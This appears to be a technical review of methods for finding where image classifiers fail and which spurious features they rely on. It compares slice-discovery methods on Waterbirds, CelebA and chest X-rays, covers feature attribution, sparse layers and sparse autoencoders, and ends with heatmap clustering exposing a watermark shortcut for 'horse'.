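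Counting the errors in each subgroup is enough if every image is labelled with the attribute that matters, such as time of day, but usually nobody has added those labels. Eyuboglu and colleagues give the example of networks that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays by recognizing the chest drain used to treat them. The dangerous errors are on patients who don't have a drain yet, and hospital records may not show that a patient has no drain.

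### Two test sets with known slices

Researchers compare slice-finding methods on datasets whose slices they already know. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Its makers cut birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of land or water, mostly matching the bird. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, report these figures for an ordinary network, tested on images with the same mix of backgrounds as the training set:

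| Group | Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.4% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 83.2% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 75.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 96.1% |

The network is about 98% accurate on the whole test set and about 95% accurate on "waterbird". A reader couldn't tell from either figure that it gets a quarter of the waterbirds on land wrong.

CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no attributes. The usual task is to tell blond people from others. Only 6% of the blond people in the training set are men, so blond men form the slice. Konforti and colleagues use the same photographs for a different task, telling men from women, and their slices are blond men and a group of women defined by make-up. Results on CelebA are therefore not always comparable.

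The usual measure is Precision@10. For each slice a method returns, the evaluator takes the ten images the method assigns to it most confidently and counts how many belong to each known slice. Each known slice receives the score of its best match, and the final score is the average over the known slices.

### Clustering images together with their errors

Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, has three steps. It first uses CLIP to turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for images with similar content. It then sorts the images into groups, each with its own typical embedding, true label and prediction. The sorting maximises the likelihood of the data, which for one image is

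Σⱼ P(j) · P(z | j) · P(y | j)^γ · P(ŷ | j)^γ

where j runs over the groups, z is the embedding, y the true label and ŷ the prediction. Without the last two factors this would be ordinary clustering by appearance. A larger γ gives groups whose members are misclassified in the same way, and a smaller one gives groups that look more alike. Finally, Domino subtracts the average embedding of the class from that of the group and picks the phrase from a prepared list whose embedding best matches the difference.

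Domino needs labelled images and the network's predictions, but not its weights. It returns groups of images, with a phrase describing each group. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested it on 1,235 cases with known slices, drawn from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. It found the slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. They warn that such a tool can give a false sense of security, since the network may also fail on slices the tool misses.

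On photographs with slices caused by a correlation, splitting the images by the cells of the confusion matrix did better than Domino's clustering, probably because a cell such as "waterbirds labelled landbird" already consists mostly of images from the slice. It makes sense for an inspector to look through those cells before running anything more elaborate.

Clustering by errors is also difficult if the network has memorised the rare images, because it then makes few errors on them. In *FACTS*, Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) therefore train a deliberately limited network. They penalise large weights so heavily that it can learn only an easy rule, such as judging birds by the background, and it confidently mislabels the images on which that rule fails. They choose the penalty strength at which the probability of the correct label varies most among images of the same class. They then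 cluster each class separately, using this network's class scores and the images' CLIP embeddings.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a Precision@10 of 1.00 on Waterbirds for both Domino and FACTS, so that dataset can't separate them. They differ on NICO++, which shows six kinds of object in six settings and has 30 known slices. When object and setting were most strongly correlated, FACTS scored 0.62 and Domino 0.27. But FACTS needs the training data, and it examines a different network from the one in use. Its slices show which shortcuts a network could learn from the data, so the inspector still has to measure how accurate the deployed network is on those slices.

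Medical images come with written reports and metadata, such as the viewing angle, which Liu and colleagues added to Domino's embeddings. They tested this on chest X-rays, using three faults planted in the classifiers on purpose. For the first, they trained a collapsed-lung classifier on data in which medical devices mostly appeared in patients without the condition. For the second, they used almost no side views in the training images of enlarged hearts. For the third, they flipped 30% of the positive labels on frontal views. They ran each test 100 times, each time training a new network on 1,000 X-rays and testing it on 300, a fifth of them from the affected group. The table gives the average Precision@10.

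| Information used | Correlation | Rare view | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Image and metadata | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Image, report and metadata | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Report and metadata | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Metadata | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| All errors, without clustering | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Metadata did best on the rare view because they include the view itself. Adding the report to the image and metadata lowered the score in every column. With wrong labels, clustering by image was no better than looking at all the errors together. The scores are somewhat inflated because Liu and colleagues reported the best of up to five slices in each run, and picking the best slice requires already knowing the answer.

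### Describing errors with a decision tree

Barlow, Singla and colleagues' method, looks for a short rule that separates a network's errors from its successes. It takes the images of one class and computes their features with an adversarially robust model, a network trained to resist small malicious changes to its input. Such a model's features tend to be recognisable when visualised. Barlow keeps the 20 features that are most informative about whether the inspected network errs, and fits a decision tree with at most three successive splits, each based on whether a feature is above or below some value. It returns the branches where errors concentrate, with example images and visualisations of the features involved.

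The network misclassified 31% of images labelled "purse". The most useful way to split these images was by the strength of a feature that appeared to respond to buckles. Images where the feature was weak had an error rate of 42% and accounted for 64% of the errors. These figures imply an error rate of about 21% on the remaining purses.

Barlow can also group images by predicted class, which shows where false positives are most common. The network's predictions of the dog breed "Rhodesian Ridgeback" were wrong 21% of the time overall, but 32% of the time when a feature that seemed to respond to dog collars was weakly activated.

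Barlow split each ImageNet class using one question. For 60% of classes when grouping images by label, and 21% when grouping by prediction, this produced a branch that had an error rate at least 10 points above the average and contained at least a fifth of the errors. Singla and colleagues used the training images, about 1,300 per class, because the validation set was too small. The network had already learned from those images, so its errors on new ones may be distributed differently.

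The rules describe correlations. The features come from another network, so the inspected classifier may not use them. Purses without a visible buckle might be harder to recognise for some other reason, such as being photographed from behind.

### Searching combinations of tags

An inspector can also start by having people or an AI model tag each image with attributes such as "indoors" or "wearing glasses". A program then looks for combinations of tags with low accuracy. HiBug2, one such program, tries combinations of up to three tags. The results are easy to read, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Forty yes-or-no tags give 80 single conditions, 3,120 pairs and 79,040 triples. Many will contain only a handful of images, and some will have low accuracy by chance.

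Zhang and colleagues ran HiBug2 on networks that locate objects in photographs. It returned 3,666 slices, and an AI judge found that 36% of them related to a known fault. In their own method, a language model writes complete descriptions, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person. Separate tags for "bicycle", "person" and "hidden" can't express which object hides the other. A second model rates how well each part of an image fits the description, and the method keeps the description only if errors become more common as the fit improves. This method returned 102 descriptions, 74% of them related to a known fault.

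### Using the concepts of an interpretable model

Tags describe the image, whether or not the network uses them. CB-SLICE, the method of Konforti and colleagues, works on a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts named concepts, such as "black bill" or "lake", and then computes the class from those predictions alone. To find the concepts behind the errors, it calculates how much the class prediction would change if it set concept i to absent or present:

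Tᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) · D(ŷ with cᵢ = 0, ŷ) + ĉᵢ · D(ŷ with cᵢ = 1, ŷ)

Here ĉᵢ is the predicted probability of the concept, ŷ the predicted class probabilities, and D the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. CB-SLICE keeps the ten concepts per class with the highest average T and clusters the misclassified images by their scores on these concepts. It then describes each cluster by the concepts that most affect which images belong to it.

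Konforti and colleagues compared it with five other methods on the same concept bottleneck models and averaged the results over five runs. Purity in the table is the share of a slice's images that belong to the matching known slice. GEORGE and k-means cluster images by the network's internal numbers, and Spotlight looks for dense regions of large errors.

| Method | Waterbirds, Precision@10 | Waterbirds, purity | CelebA, Precision@10 | CelebA, purity |
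|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Domino | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| HiBug2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| GEORGE | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| K-means | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Spotlight | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

These figures are for models that learned concepts and classes together. When the models learned the concepts first, CB-SLICE had a smaller lead over Domino in Precision@10 on Waterbirds, 0.78 to 0.72.

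Part of the lead comes from clustering only misclassified images. Based on the accuracies that Konforti and colleagues report, the model in the table made about 95 errors on Waterbirds. A random draw from those errors would have an average purity of about 0.24 for the two known slices, compared with 0.03 for a random draw from all the images. Domino's scores here are low compared with the 1.00 that Zhang and colleagues report, probably because the test images differ. The official Waterbirds validation set has balanced backgrounds, while the one used here has only 44 waterbirds on land among 3,696 images.

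CB-SLICE's descriptions can be more specific than "wrong background". The network labelled about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so water alone did not cause the errors. In one slice of misclassified landbirds, the network wrongly predicted the concept "medium size", and 94% of the birds with that concept are waterbirds. In another test, networks added two handwritten digits. CB-SLICE found a slice where the network read both digits correctly but gave the wrong sum because that pair was rare in training.

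The method needs concept labels, 116 per image for Waterbirds, and a network built around them. To inspect an ordinary classifier, the inspector has to train a concept model as a substitute, and the substitute may fail in different ways. For images of waterbirds on land, the two kinds of concept model scored 48% and 64%, while the ordinary network scored 75%.

### Starting from the model

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) starts without any images. It fills the blanks in a short text prompt, uses an image generator to turn the prompt into a picture, and passes the picture to the classifier. It then adjusts the words to raise the probability of the chosen class, and repeats. The final words describe what the classifier associates with that class. Carnemolla and colleagues found that none of the five most active features for "dog sled" in a robust ResNet-50 included a sled.

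They form the slices by using CLIP to find the dataset images that best match the words, so this step does require data. They tested the slices indirectly, by retraining the classifier to do well on them. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the network does worst, rose from 48% with ordinary training to 91% on CelebA, and from 63% to 90.5% on Waterbirds. Retraining the same way with the true group labels gave about 90% on both. Finding the words takes about ten minutes per class, or roughly a week for all of ImageNet when processing one class at a time.

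### Do people draw the right conclusions from a slice?

Someone still has to identify what the images in a slice have in common. In the Barlow study, 14 machine learning practitioners each looked at two groups of images, and 10 of them could describe the features behind both, though this doesn't show whether their descriptions were right.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023). They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs and ran Domino and another clustering method, PlaneSpot, on five classes, including "giraffe" and "broccoli". Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 slices of 20 images. For each slice, they described the kind of image they thought the network did badly on. Some slices contained random errors, for comparison.

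The researchers then searched for up to 40 images that matched each description, including ones outside the slice. They counted a description as correct if accuracy on those images was more than 20 points below accuracy on the class. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the images shown | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
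| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. For 75% of the slices from the two methods, the three students who saw the same slice did not all describe the same group.

Descriptions that fitted their slice well were about as likely to be correct as descriptions in general. Among those that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the methods look for errors. Suppose a dataset has 200 photographs of trains at night and the network gets 180 of them right. A method that groups the 20 errors produces a coherent slice, and a person who sees it is likely to conclude that the network can't recognise trains at night, although it is right 90% of the time.

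An inspector should therefore treat the description as a guess and test it by measuring accuracy on other images that fit it, chosen without looking at the predictions. Johnson and colleagues also suggest searching for counterexamples, which in this case would be images of trains at night that the network recognises. Asking several people to describe the slice independently gives more guesses to test.

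### Errors that the data do not contain

Zhang and colleagues point out that slice discovery depends on what the evaluation data cover. It is therefore poorly suited to finding spurious class extension, such as labelling an empty bird feeder "hummingbird", because without pictures of empty feeders there are no such errors to cluster. Barlow's grouping by prediction would place these errors among all the images that the network labels "hummingbird", but it also requires the data to include pictures of empty feeders.

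Within the hummingbird class, the network may even look strongest on pictures with a feeder. If its accuracy were 99% with a feeder and 88% without one, a slicing method might return "hummingbirds without a feeder" as the weak subgroup. That would be a useful hint that the network relies on feeders, but the gap could also arise because birds at feeders are larger and sharper in the picture. It also would not show whether a feeder alone is enough to trigger the label.

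DEXTER can generate pictures of things the dataset doesn't contain, so it could in principle arrive at the word "feeder" by itself. But its slices again consist of dataset images. An inspector has to suspect the feeder before collecting photographs of feeders without birds.

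## Reading which features make up the score of one class

An inspector can separate the hummingbird score into the contributions of individual features and come to suspect that the network relies on bird feeders. This works on pictures that the network labels correctly, so the inspector doesn't need misclassified pictures or photographs of empty feeders.

In an invented example, two photographs both get a "hummingbird" score of 5.5. One shows a bird in flight, and the other shows a feeder with a small, blurred bird. Each product in the table is a class weight times a feature's value.

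| Feature | Bird in flight | Blurred bird at a feeder |
|---|---|---|
| Beak | 1.5 × 2.0 = 3.0 | 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 |
| Wings | 1.0 × 3.0 = 3.0 | 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.6 |
| Feeder | 1.2 × 0.0 = 0.0 | 1.2 × 4.0 = 4.8 |
| Constant | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Class score | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Without the feeder, the second photograph would score only 0.7. A real ResNet-50 has 2,048 such rows for every class, and nobody has labelled them "beak" or "feeder". The inspector has to pick a few and work out what each one responds to.

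### Ranking features by their average contribution

Singla and Feizi pick the features that contribute most to a class on average. They take the training images that the network assigns to class k, average the value of each feature over them, and multiply by the class weight:

importance of feature j for class k = wₖⱼ · mean of φⱼ(x)

The method ranks features by importance, without considering errors, and keeps the top five. Barlow, described earlier, selects features that help predict errors, so it cannot find a spurious feature when that feature leads to the right answer.

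Singla and Feizi show what a feature responds to by displaying the five images of the predicted class on which it is strongest. They add heatmaps that mark where the feature responds in each image, and copies of the images altered to make the feature stronger. The altered copies help when a heatmap is ambiguous. In one case, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and strengthening the feature brought out the wires.

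Five crowd workers then judge whether the feature shows part of the main object, a separate object or the background. If at least three choose either a separate object or the background, the feature counts as spurious for that class. Across 232 classes, the workers labelled 160 of 1,160 features spurious. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", they labelled all five features spurious. Spurious features were more common among those ranked fourth and fifth than among those ranked higher, which suggests that there are more beyond the top five.

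In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) extended the labels to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious features in 357 classes. They also checked whether a feature keeps its meaning beyond the few images used to label it. For each class and feature, they took the 260 training images with the highest values for that feature and showed workers the heatmaps of 15 of them. Most workers saw the same thing throughout for 96% of the core features but only 87% of the spurious ones.

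A feature is "core" or "spurious" only in relation to a class. One feature that seems to respond to mountains is spurious for "Alpine ibex", "marmot" and "ski", but core for three other classes, including "valley" and "volcano". The network needs the feature for those three classes, so the fault is the feature's weight in the score of a class such as "marmot".

### Finding the directions in which a class varies

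Neuhaus and colleagues study how images of the same class differ. Their method, class-wise neural principal component analysis, applies a standard statistical technique that finds the directions in which data points vary most.

They begin by multiplying each feature by its class weight, as in the table above, but they keep the products separate:

ψₖ(x) = (wₖ₁ · φ₁(x), wₖ₂ · φ₂(x), …)

The weighting matters because a feature may vary a lot among hummingbird images without affecting the "hummingbird" score. The method computes the list of weighted features for every training image of the class and subtracts the class average, ψ̄ₖ. The analysis then returns directions v₁, v₂ and so on, at right angles to each other. The images vary most along v₁, and v₂ captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

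The contribution of component l to the class score of image x is

αₗ(x) = (sum of the entries of vₗ) · ⟨ψₖ(x) − ψ̄ₖ, vₗ⟩

The part in angle brackets measures how far the image lies from the class average along direction vₗ. Multiplying by the sum of the entries converts that distance into points of class score. The full score is then

sₖ(x) = Σₗ αₗ(x) + a constant

where the constant is the same for every image. Nothing has been lost or approximated, since this is the original score with its terms regrouped.

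A program also generates a picture for each component. It starts from a uniform grey image and changes the pixels over 200 steps to increase αₗ, with a limit on the total change. Because the starting image is blank, anything recognisable in the result comes from the network. Singla and Feizi instead start from photographs in which the feature is already strong, so their altered copies can still contain the class object.

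Each class has 2,048 components, too many for a person to inspect, so Neuhaus and colleagues synthesise pictures for only the 128 with the most variance. They then keep the ten components whose pictures the network assigns to the class most confidently. High confidence suggests that the component could trigger the prediction by itself, which is what makes a spurious feature harmful.

A person then looks at the ten pictures, each with the five training images that have the highest αₗ and with heatmaps for all of them. The person marks a component as spurious if it meets all of these conditions:

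- The synthesised picture mainly shows something other than the class object.
- The five training images consistently show that same thing.
- The heatmaps lie mostly outside the class object.

The synthesised picture for the second component of "hummingbird" showed a feeder and no bird, and the training images with the highest values for that component also showed feeders. This suggested that the classifier was treating feeders as evidence for the class, which tests with real photographs of feeders without hummingbirds later confirmed.

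### What averages and variation each miss

Suppose 15% of hummingbird training images show a feeder, and the feeder feature adds 4.8 points to the hummingbird score of those images and nothing to the rest. Its average contribution is 0.15 × 4.8 = 0.72 points. If five features that respond to parts of the bird each add at least one point on average, the feeder feature is not among the top five.

The variance of the feeder's contribution is 4.8² × 0.15 × 0.85, or about 2.9, compared with 1 for a bird feature whose contribution typically varies by one point around its average. The feeder therefore comes first when the inspector ranks features by variation. If the feeder varies independently of the other features, one component represents almost nothing else, with αₗ = 4.8 − 0.72 = 4.08 for images with a feeder and −0.72 for the rest.

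Neuhaus and colleagues tested this difference by analysing the same robust network that Singla and Feizi had used. For "hummingbird", the five top-ranked features showed similar pictures and missed the feeder, while the top five components covered more varied groups of images. For "badger", three of the five top-ranked features shared the same five strongest training images. For "groom", four of the five showed nearly the same thing, while the components separated out a bride, ceiling lights, and trees or bushes. Components can also overlap, and the worst class, "lumbermill", had ten pairs of identical images among its top five components, but the worst class for single features had 28 such pairs.

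Ranking by variation, by contrast, would miss a spurious feature that contributed equally to every training image of a class, because that contribution would disappear into the constant term. An average would reveal it. In practice, the strength of a feature nearly always varies somewhat. Neuhaus and colleagues did detect the fault in the class "puck", where the puck is often too small to see and the network relies on hockey players and the edge of the rink.

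The formula for αₗ leaves a less obvious gap. If the feeder added 4.8 points to some images and the bird features always fell by 4.8 points in the same images, the entries of the direction describing this change would sum to zero. The component would have a large variance but an αₗ of zero, so the person judging the pictures would never see it. The two photographs in the first table form such a pair. The method therefore works best when spurious evidence adds to the evidence from the object.

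### Why 630 and 322 are not comparable

The person who judged the components took about 45 seconds per class, or about 13 hours for all of ImageNet. They marked 337 components as spurious. A second person checked these and rejected 15, which left 322 in 233 classes. That is about half the 630 features that crowd workers had labelled spurious, but the two studies counted different things.

| | Ranked features | Principal components |
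|---|---|---|
| Inspected per class | 5 | 10 |
| Looking for | Any spurious feature | Harmful spurious features |
| Who decides | Majority of five crowd workers | Two people who must agree |
| Marked spurious | 630 of 5,000 (12.6%) | 322 of 10,000 (3.2%) |
| Classes affected | 357 | 233 |

The studies also used different robust networks, and the larger count includes duplicates. Workers labelled three of the four nearly identical features for "groom" spurious and one core. Three of the four votes were split three to two, so one changed vote would have reversed each of those labels. When Neuhaus and colleagues applied the looser criteria to components from the same network, they found more spurious features than had been found with the ranking.

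In their stricter procedure, however, the second person saw only the components that the first had marked, and so could remove false alarms but not find anything the first had missed. Neither method is likely to help with attributes that have no location in the picture. Singla and Feizi give a person's gender or race as examples, because a heatmap can't point to them.

The amounts of work involved are also hard to compare. Labelling 5,000 pairs of class and feature took 25,000 crowd judgements, not counting a further round to check the heatmaps. The 13 hours don't include the computing time for synthesising 128,000 pictures. An inspector who already has a suspicious class from the accuracy table needs less than a minute for the human part.

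### Reading a robust network in place of the deployed one

Both methods depend on an adversarially robust model because maximising a component of an ordinary network produces what looks to people like meaningless noise. But robust networks are less accurate, and few developers deploy them. The robust network that Neuhaus and colleagues used labels 57.4% of ImageNet test images correctly, against 81.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50 in the same comparison.

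The inspector is therefore reading the scores of a substitute network. Most of the faults that Neuhaus and colleagues found also appeared in ordinary networks, probably because the faults come from training images that all these networks share. The researchers note that not every network picks up every correlation. The substitute may also produce false alarms, since Singla, Moayeri and Feizi found that adversarial training makes ResNets more sensitive to spurious features.

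A method that does not need a robust model supports some of these findings. *UNBOX* (2026) searches for words and generated images that trigger a class, without access to the network's internal numbers or training data. In an ordinary ResNet-50, general scenes of typing triggered "space bar" whether or not the key was visible, which matches what the crowd workers concluded about that class. Water, waves and marine animals often triggered "snorkel" even when no snorkel was present.

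### Giving each class fewer features

Instead of choosing a few of 2,048 features to look at, an inspector can refit the final layer so that it uses only a few. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, keep the rest of the network fixed and train a new final layer with a penalty called the elastic net. In outline, training minimises

prediction error + λ · ( a · Σ|wⱼ| + (1 − a)/2 · Σwⱼ² )

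The sum of absolute values pushes many weights to exactly zero, and the sum of squares keeps the remaining ones small. The constant a sets the balance between the two. Wong and colleagues fit the layer for a series of values of λ, from one large enough to make every weight zero down to one that leaves nearly all of them nonzero. They then choose the sparsest layer whose accuracy is within five percentage points of the best.

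On ImageNet this leaves 20 to 30 features per class. To see how much the most prominent features explain, they measured accuracy with only the ten largest weights for each class, then with only the rest.

| Final layer of an ordinary ResNet-50 | All features | Ten largest weights only | All other weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |

With the original layer, the network does nearly as well without its ten largest weights as with only those ten. A list of the top ten features would therefore describe only part of what it does. The same concern applies to any inspection that stops at the top five, although Singla and Feizi rank features by average contribution, which may capture more than weight alone. With the sparse layer, the ten largest weights account for almost all of the network's performance.

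People also understand the sparse version better. Wong and colleagues showed crowd workers visualisations of five features that a network used for a class, with each feature's weight but without the class name. The workers then guessed which of three images the network would score highest for that class. Over 1,000 tasks, they were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the original, where chance would be 33%.

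In a second task, workers saw images from two classes that strongly activated the same feature. They described what the images had in common and decided, for each class, whether it was part of the object or its surroundings. The patterns they called spurious included a chain-link fence for "ballplayer" and water for "snorkel". Using two classes is sensible because images of one class share many things besides the one that activates the feature.

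A sparse layer can also help explain individual errors. In more than 30% of the misclassified images, setting one feature to zero was enough to correct the prediction. Workers who didn't know either label recognised the strongest feature for the wrong class in about 70% of the images, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen feature.

The refitted network is a new classifier, so its faults may differ from the original's. Adding a spurious pattern to a picture consistently changed the refitted network's prediction, but changed the original's only in some cases. The deployed layer could also have a fault that the sparse layer doesn't show, if the penalty removes a feature that helps on only a few images, such as the feeder.

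More recent designs also retrain the features. *QPM* (2025) typically gives every class exactly five features and allows only the weights 0 and 1, so a class score is the sum of five numbers. It chooses the features and assigns them to classes by solving an optimisation problem, then retrains the network with this assignment fixed. There are fewer features than classes, so classes share them. *CHiQPM* (2025) also sets negative feature values to zero, so no feature can lower a class score. It increases the number of class pairs that differ in a single feature, so a reader can see exactly what separates two similar classes.

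*DINO-QPM* (2026) applies the approach to a large general-purpose vision model, and *MonoQPM* (2026) splits features that respond to several things into separate concepts. These designs suit a developer who is still building a classifier, but an auditor learns little from them about a finished one, because retraining it may remove the fault or introduce a different one.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single feature may respond to several unrelated things, which makes any list of features hard to read. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small extra network that rewrites the features φ as a longer list z, in which most numbers are zero, and then reconstructs the features from that list:

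z = ReLU(A·φ + a), φ̂ = B·z + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts A, B, a and b so that the reconstruction φ̂ stays close to φ and the entries of z, called latents, stay small.

If the autoencoder works on the last hidden layer, the class score splits up in the same way as before. Replacing φ with φ̂ in the score formula gives

sₖ(x) ≈ Σₘ zₘ(x) · ⟨wₖ, Bₘ⟩ + a constant

where Bₘ is the column of B that belongs to latent m. Each latent thus has a class weight of its own, ⟨wₖ, Bₘ⟩, and the inspector can rank latents just as Singla and Feizi rank features. Unlike the regrouping into principal components, this is approximate, and whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct is missing from the sum.

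Latents tend to match things that people have names for. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared latents with objects that people had outlined in photographs. The latents matched these objects better than ordinary principal components or clusters did on almost every measure. The comparison did not include principal components weighted for one class.

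Many latents still respond to several classes. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model. In one late layer, 90 latents each responded to all the ImageNet classes in a broader group, such as whales, woodwind instruments or warships, and to no others. Training a new final layer on the latents instead of the original features raised accuracy for DINOv2, but lowered it from 80.1% to 78.3% for a ResNet trained only on ImageNet. The ResNet result matters because inspectors often work with networks like this ResNet.

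Knowing what a latent responds to doesn't show that the prediction depends on that latent. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) studies a network that recognises 70 aircraft families with 92% accuracy. One latent mostly responded to rear landing gear. The 50 image patches that activated it most strongly all came from Boeing 737s, though some showed the engine area instead.

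Sharma set eight such latents to zero, one at a time. The score of the correct class fell by 0.1 points on average, and no prediction changed. Blurring the image region around the strongest patch lowered the score by 4.5 points and changed 22% of predictions. The region mattered, but the network's evidence about it was probably spread over many latents. An inspector who finds a "feeder" latent with a small class weight should therefore look for others like it before dismissing it.

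People usually still have to work out what a latent stands for, and *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) notes that vision lacked the automatic labelling available for language models. Later that year, Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, used a language model that accepts images to write the descriptions, and they also automated the sorting of concepts. For each class and concept, they mask the part of the image that shows the concept, and then everything except that part. They measure how each change affects CLIP's score for the match between the image and the class name. Concepts that matter much more than average are "target" concepts, and the rest are "context". A context concept that is unusually strong in images of the class counts as a "bias".

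The method found an average of 2.45 bias concepts per class across several datasets. For example, about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback sea turtle pictures show the turtle on a beach, and only 15% show it underwater. In another dataset, the method linked "bird" to bird feeders. But these results describe the datasets, and a given classifier may not rely on these concepts. The threshold is also relative to the other concepts in the class, so the method will tend to flag something in every class.

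Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, apply an automatic rule to the classifier itself. For each class, they use a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers all layers of a vision transformer to find the internal concept that most influences the class score. They then look for other concepts that feed strongly into it but are seldom active in images of the class. In the two classes they report, the rule picked out bird feeders for "hummingbird" and graffiti for "freight car", the same features that Neuhaus and colleagues had found by eye.

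The rule works for the feeder because only a minority of hummingbird pictures contain one. It would probably fail for "snorkel", because water is visible in most snorkel pictures and the rule treats any concept that is both influential and common as a genuine cause of the prediction. A person, or a model with information about what a snorkel is, still has to decide that water is not part of one.

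## Grouping a class's explanations to find unusual decision strategies

A network can arrive at the same label in several ways, which researchers call decision strategies. In the invented example of the two hummingbird photographs, one picture reached a score of 5.5 through the bird's beak and wings and the other mostly through a feeder. To find these strategies, an inspector can explain each prediction of the class separately and then group similar explanations. A small or odd group may reveal a strategy that disappears in an average over the class.

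### Why one heatmap settles little

The usual explanation of a single prediction is a heatmap. Most of the work described here makes heatmaps by layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the class score among the features and then continues dividing it back to the pixels. Each feature starts with the points it contributed to the score. It passes them on to the neurons in the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed to its value:

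Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₘ zₘⱼ) · Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j (the points it holds), and zᵢⱼ is the amount neuron i contributed to neuron j. If the feeder feature holds 4.8 points, and two neurons supplied 3 units and 1 unit of its value, they receive 3.6 and 1.2 points. The procedure repeats this for every layer, and in its basic form all the pixels' points add up to the class score.

A sensible heatmap for one image is weak evidence about the class because, as Delzer and Bender point out, many images don't contain the spurious feature. If a fifth of a class's images contain it, five randomly chosen images will all lack it about a third of the time. If only 2% contain it, a random sample of 100 images will miss it 13% of the time.

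A heatmap shows where the evidence is, but not what the network recognised there. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues found that heatmaps for a bird classifier nearly always marked the head or upper body, whatever the species. An inspector can't tell from such a map whether the eye's colour, its shape or both mattered.

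### Clustering the heatmaps of a class

Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, sorts the heatmaps of a whole class automatically. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced it with these steps:

1. Compute a heatmap of the class score for every image of the class.
2. Shrink all the heatmaps to one size. The researchers added up the relevance within each cell of a 20 × 20 grid, and grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave similar results.
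3. Link each heatmap to the k heatmaps most similar to it. They set k to log n for n images, which is about 6 for 400 images.
4. Find groups of heatmaps with many links inside the group and few to the outside.
5. Look at images and heatmaps from each group and work out what they have in common.

The fourth step uses spectral clustering. Let W be a table with a 1 for every linked pair of heatmaps and a 0 for every other pair, and let D be a diagonal table with the number of links of each heatmap. The method computes the eigenvalues of

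L = D − W

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the inspector looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump. If the first four are small and the fifth is much larger, the class has about four groups. A standard clustering method then uses the eigenvectors to assign each heatmap to a group.

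The second-smallest eigenvalue also helps to decide which classes to inspect first, because it is close to zero when a class nearly splits into separate groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of L to compare classes of different sizes. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended the method to larger datasets. The extended method draws a map of each class from the eigenvectors and ranks classes by how cleanly their groups separate.

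### The watermark on the horses

Lapuschkin and colleagues tried SpRAy on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. They compared a deep network, trained on ImageNet and then adapted to the 20 classes, with an older design called a Fisher vector classifier. The Fisher vector classifier computes statistics of small image patches and weights them separately for eight regions of the picture.

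The two classifiers did almost equally well on horses. The average precision in the table measures how consistently a classifier ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one.

| | Fisher vector classifier | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision for "horse" | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Groups of heatmaps for "horse" | Four | One |
| Main evidence | Watermark, hurdles, horse and rider | Horse and rider |
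| Effect of cutting the watermark out of a horse picture | No longer recognised as a horse | Almost none |

About a fifth of the horse pictures came from the same online archive and carried its copyright watermark at the bottom, often in the left corner. The mark covered few pixels, and the dataset's users had overlooked it for years. When the researchers pasted it onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the car "horse". These demonstrations used single pictures, but results on the test set supported them. The classifier recognized a considerably larger share of horses when the watermark was present than when it was absent, while the deep network did about equally well in both cases.

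Clustering the photographs themselves, without heatmaps, did not reveal the watermark. It grouped pictures by colour and composition.

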